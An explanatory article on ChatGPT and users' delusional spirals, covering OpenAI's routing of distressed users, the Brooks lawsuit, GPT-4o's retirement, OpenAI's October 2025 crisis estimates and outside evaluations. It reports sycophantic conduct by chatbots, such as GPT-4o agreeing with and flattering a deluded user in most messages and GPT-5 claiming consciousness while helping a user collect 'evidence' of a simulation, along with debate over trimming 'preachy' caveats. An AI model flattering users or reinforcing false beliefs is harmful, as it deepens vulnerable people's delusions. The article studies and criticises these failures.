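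Routing offered adults more. ChatGPT already had software that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. OpenAI planned to send conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. This would also reach people who had gone back to GPT-4o and keep the response inside the conversation. However, a detector looking for distress could easily miss a user who is elated. In late October, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations.

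In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users could choose a friendlier personality and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. These changes seem to conflict with the "emotional boundaries" on the project's list of values. Altman's position has some merit, since most adults can enjoy a flirtatious chatbot without harm, but Vasan's finding about long conversations suggests that it was too early to call the serious problems mitigated.

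OpenAI also faced commercial pressure. That same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI had written in August that its goal was not to hold people's attention. More daily users doesn't necessarily mean longer sessions, but the April update had also done well on how often users returned daily, so the number of daily users can rise for bad reasons.

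No reaction from Brisson to Altman's announcement is known.

### The lawsuits

In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts, alleging that ChatGPT had caused delusions, breakdowns and suicides. Every case involved GPT-4o, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special*. Patriquin reports that the Human Line Project had referred Brooks and others to the lawyers. Milton writes that Brooks approached Meetali Jain himself in June, and both accounts may be true.

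Brooks wants damages, a refund of his subscription and a court order that would force OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Under the order, the company would have to:

- change the design to reduce psychological dependency, and display clear warnings about it;
- alert a user's emergency contacts to suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs;
- stop giving false and misleading advice;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures;
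- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor and publish its internal safety tests every year.

The warnings and published tests are close to what Brisson himself has asked for, and the audits would add the outside check that OpenAI's promises in April lacked. Other demands are harder to defend. No language model can avoid false statements entirely, and mandatory alerts about delusional beliefs could expose many people who are merely eccentric, because delusions are hard to detect reliably.

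The Tech Justice Law Project also faults OpenAI for not ending dangerous conversations automatically, and argues that the company already had safer designs for dealing with copyright infringement. The comparison is a little unfair, because a request for famous song lyrics is much easier to recognise than a delusion.

Brooks has good evidence of what ChatGPT told him. By his lawyers' count, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times. Milton reports that Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of over 200 messages and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. The complaint is careless in places. It calls Brooks "her", once gives his surname as Madden, and mentions the loss of a job and an apartment, details that apparently belong to another plaintiff. According to Milton, Brooks kept his job throughout the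 spiral and resigned at the end of 2025 to work for the project. These mistakes don't affect the chat logs, but they are a reason to check the complaint's account of the harm against other sources.

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, TechCrunch reported. It also said it worked with clinicians and trained ChatGPT to recognise distress. The suit accuses Altman of rushing GPT-4o to market. OpenAI had already responded to that charge in 2024, saying it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". OpenAI had not filed a defence to Brooks's suit when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

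By then a court had combined several of the mental health cases into a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company urged people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Brooks was still waiting for news of his case when The Hustle profiled him some time after April 2026. It is unclear whether a court had ruled on his claims by late 2026.

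### Product changes in early 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available to outside developers, so other companies could keep building chatbots with it.

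The same announcement included changes in the other direction. Users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and continued work on a version for adults. An update on 3 March, GPT-5.3 Instant, reduced what OpenAI called unnecessary caveats. A man who thinks he has broken the world's encryption badly needs caveats, so the effect on users like him depends on whether the model can tell his situation from one where caveats are a nuisance, such as a request for a recipe.

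Two other plans address gaps OpenAI left in 2025. In February, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. This is a voluntary version of the alerts Brooks wants a court to require. It is much easier to justify on privacy grounds, but people would have to set it up while they are well, since someone deep in a spiral is unlikely to name a relative who doubts them. OpenAI was also developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which could catch the failure Vasan described.

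Brisson testified in Ottawa three days before OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o. He has made no known comment on that decision or on the trusted contact feature.

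## What do OpenAI's October 2025 estimates show?

OpenAI's estimates show that many people display possible signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT, but they don't show how many of those people ChatGPT harmed. The company released the figures on 27 October 2025, in the same post that reported the rerouting of sensitive conversations. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

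The post gave only percentages. Journalists calculated the numbers of people from Altman's statement earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of…* (2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* both give estimates of 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups.

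Adding these estimates together would count some users more than once, such as those who are both suicidal and very attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI says the groups overlap, so the total number of people must be below 2.96 million, and it could be as low as 1.2 million if the overlap is complete. WIRED at first combined the two groups of 1.2 million and corrected its story the next day.

### How OpenAI counted

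OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how ChatGPT should respond to them. It used the guides to measure how often such conversations occur in real use. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% refers to possible emergencies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have counted a user like Brooks, who held one elaborate false belief and kept his job throughout.

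The company has said little else about its method. It told WIRED that it can take a user's chat history into account. For example, a sudden claim to a Nobel-worthy discovery could be a warning sign in someone who had never discussed science with ChatGPT. Such a detector might have flagged Brooks. But OpenAI has not published its definition of a delusion. The Observer reported, in an investigation also published by the Pulitzer Center, that members of OpenAI's own Expert Council on Well-Being and AI did not know how the company had reached its figure. One member, speaking anonymously, wanted more information.

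### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. For example, suppose a detector classifies 99% of affected users and 99% of unaffected users correctly. (The 99% is an assumption because OpenAI has not published its system's accuracy.) If 0.07% of 800 million users are affected, the detector would correctly flag about 554,000 of the 560,000 affected users. It would also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million people, so only about 6.5% of the users it flagged would actually be affected.

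Counting every alarm from this detector as a real case would suggest that 1.07% of users were in crisis, 15 times the true rate. OpenAI must therefore have used a far stricter detector or corrected for false alarms, unless its 0.07% figure is badly inflated. It doesn't say which, though it acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of cases. The estimate could also be too low if the system missed elated users.

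When a safeguard detects distress, its response has to be harmless if the detection is wrong. The hypothetical detector flags more than 14 unaffected people for each affected one, so its alerts would be a terrible basis for calling the police or a relative, but a good one for switching to a more careful model or asking whether the user has slept.

If a second, equally accurate detector checked only the flagged users and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 87% of the people it flagged would really be affected. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a novelist writing a manic character could fool both detectors. Even if they were, about 630,000 people a week would be flagged twice, too many for human staff to review carefully.

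### Symptoms, worsening and cause

The estimates bear only on whether people show symptoms while using ChatGPT, not on whether it worsens their symptoms or causes illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Discussions of the figures tend to conflate these three claims. Futurism, for example, introduced the estimates as the company's count of users showing signs of "AI psychosis", which assumes that the chatbot contributed to the symptoms. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, urge caution with the 0.07% because it is not yet possible to separate cases that a chatbot caused or worsened from those that merely coincided with its use.

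OpenAI could probably test whether ChatGPT worsens symptoms. It could publish the weekly rates for early 2025 and check whether signs of psychosis rose when the sycophantic April update came out and fell after the company withdrew it. Showing that ChatGPT causes new illness would be harder and require following users and similar non-users for months or years.

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% looks small compared with rates of mental illness in the population. Schizophrenia alone affects about one in 300 people worldwide. An anonymous commenter in a PieFed forum thread about the WIRED story pointed out that 2.8% of Americans have bipolar disorder in a given year, and concluded that OpenAI's rates "aren't notably high". OpenAI similarly argued that distress exists in every society and that a growing user base will include some of it.

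A yearly rate of diagnosis and a weekly rate of signs in chats measure different things, though. Most people with bipolar disorder are not manic in a given week, and some of those who are won't show signs of it in their chats. OpenAI's figure may also include people who would not meet the criteria for any diagnosis. The weekly rate can't be converted into a yearly one, either. If the same users showed signs every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.07%, but if they were different users each week, it would be about 3.6%. The commenter may be right, but the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are unusually unwell. A person who is already manic needs a careful reply from the chatbot, whatever made them ill.

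### What OpenAI's test scores mean

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 on 3 October had made ChatGPT much safer. For the automated tests and the figures from real use, OpenAI compared the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Automated test score, August to October GPT-5 | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies in real use that broke OpenAI's guidelines, against August GPT-5 |
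|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer | about 80% fewer |

The largest improvement, from 27% to 92%, partly reflects how OpenAI designed the test. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, and had language models grade the answers. A new model would probably score higher on those cases even if it were little better overall. Scores on two older self-harm tests in the addendum rose less, from 87% to 93% and from 80.5% to 89%.

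Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test showed. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies across the three areas and found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health than with GPT-4o. The two figures needn't match, since the baselines differ. But a 39% cut leaves about six in ten of the undesired replies, and OpenAI did not say how common they were to begin with.

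The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, while two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A score of 97% therefore means that the model followed OpenAI's written rules, but not necessarily that a clinician would approve of its reply. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply recommends human company, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. Casey Newton objected in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* that the question invites the user to keep chatting and compliment the chatbot.

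OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The chart it published with this claim covers requests for suicide or self-harm instructions. The Human Line Project is most concerned with a different problem, delusions that build up over weeks.

Tests like these can show that an update changed the model's behaviour as the company intended, on cases it had anticipated, but as WIRED pointed out, they can't show whether a user in crisis gets help sooner. They are still useful. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models, and OpenAI (2025) confirmed when it released GPT-5.1 in November that it had expanded those tests. This partly meets Brisson's later request in Ottawa for pre-launch studies. The update did not resolve his complaint about hallucination. The hallucination rate on a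 set of about 4,000 factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside OpenAI also found that earlier versions of ChatGPT did poorly and later ones did better. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, before the update. They used 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 ordinary ones, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version wrote them. With GPT-5, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about nine times as high for the psychotic prompts as for the ordinary ones. The ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 43 for the free version, though the margins of error overlap. Grandiose prompts were more likely than delusional ones to get a bad reply, which is worrying because so many of the project's cases involve grand discoveries. By the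 time the journal published the results in March 2026, OpenAI had released at least two newer versions, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

Nicholls and colleagues provide an example of the same weakness. In September 2025 a researcher played "Lee" in the ordinary ChatGPT app, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 adopted the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence. This transcript was the basis of the five-model test in which GPT-5.2, released that December, did well. This is only one scenario. Morrin and Pollak, who co-wrote the paper, have also declared OpenAI funding for other research, according to Morrin and colleagues.

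The best outside evidence on the October update may come from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), although the study was not designed to test it. The study used 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played the user. GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's developer interface, showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in mid-August. By early October, helpful behaviour clearly outweighed harmful behaviour. The interface is supposed to supply whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT is using, so the 3 October update is a likely explanation, but the paper does not identify the cause.

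In the ChatGPT app, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user almost once per reply. In one conversation the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and ChatGPT carried on as if this were plausible. The study is independent of OpenAI but not entirely independent of the Human Line Project's collaborators, because the project was planning research in late 2025 with one co-author, Zeynep Tufekci of Princeton University.

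*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, about 50% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But adding 350 earlier messages to the excerpts raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. OpenAI had reported good progress on long conversations ten months before the paper appeared.

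### Reactions to the estimates

There is no record of Brisson, Brooks or the project commenting directly on the estimates. Reporters have repeatedly set OpenAI's figures beside the project's case count, so readers could easily think they had. Dupré gives Brisson's tally of nearly 250 claims and then adds the 560,000 herself. Patriquin, not Brisson, described the project's cases as a small sample of hundreds of thousands of users. The Hustle multiplied the 0.07% by a billion users to get nearly 700,000, but the billion counted monthly users and OpenAI's rate is weekly.

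Neither number supports the other, because the project has collected accounts of harm over many months, while OpenAI estimated possible signs of illness in one week, whether or not ChatGPT had done any harm. In their paper, Brisson, Morrin and colleagues are more careful than the press. They describe the project's reports as "preliminary signal detection" rather than evidence of prevalence, and do not cite OpenAI's estimates. Three months after the post, Brisson told the Commons committee that research on emotional harm still lacked real data. This suggests that OpenAI's figures had not satisfied him, though he may not have had them in mind.

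Robin Feldman of the AI Law & Innovation Institute credited OpenAI for its transparency, according to Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent*. Newton also welcomed the figures and hoped for an update within a year that would show whether the changes had worked. When the BBC asked about criticism of the numbers, OpenAI replied that even a small percentage is a meaningful number of people, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted.

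Adler had already warned that AI companies prefer to publish material that makes them look good, Raicu recalls in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI's post fits Adler's description, since its subtitle advertises a 65% to 80% fall in bad responses. Jain, whose organisation represents Brooks, wants regulators and courts to oversee the companies, although she was talking about OpenAI's changes of plan over erotic content rather than its statistics.

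There is a strong case for an outside audit because only OpenAI can see both the conversations and the detector. An auditor could have clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with names removed, and publish how often the detector was wrong. Privacy is a fair objection because automated tools miss some names. The Stanford team had to check its excerpts by hand, and it kept the longer versions private because it could not reliably make them anonymous. An audit would therefore have to happen inside OpenAI, with the auditors free to publish the error rates but not the chats.
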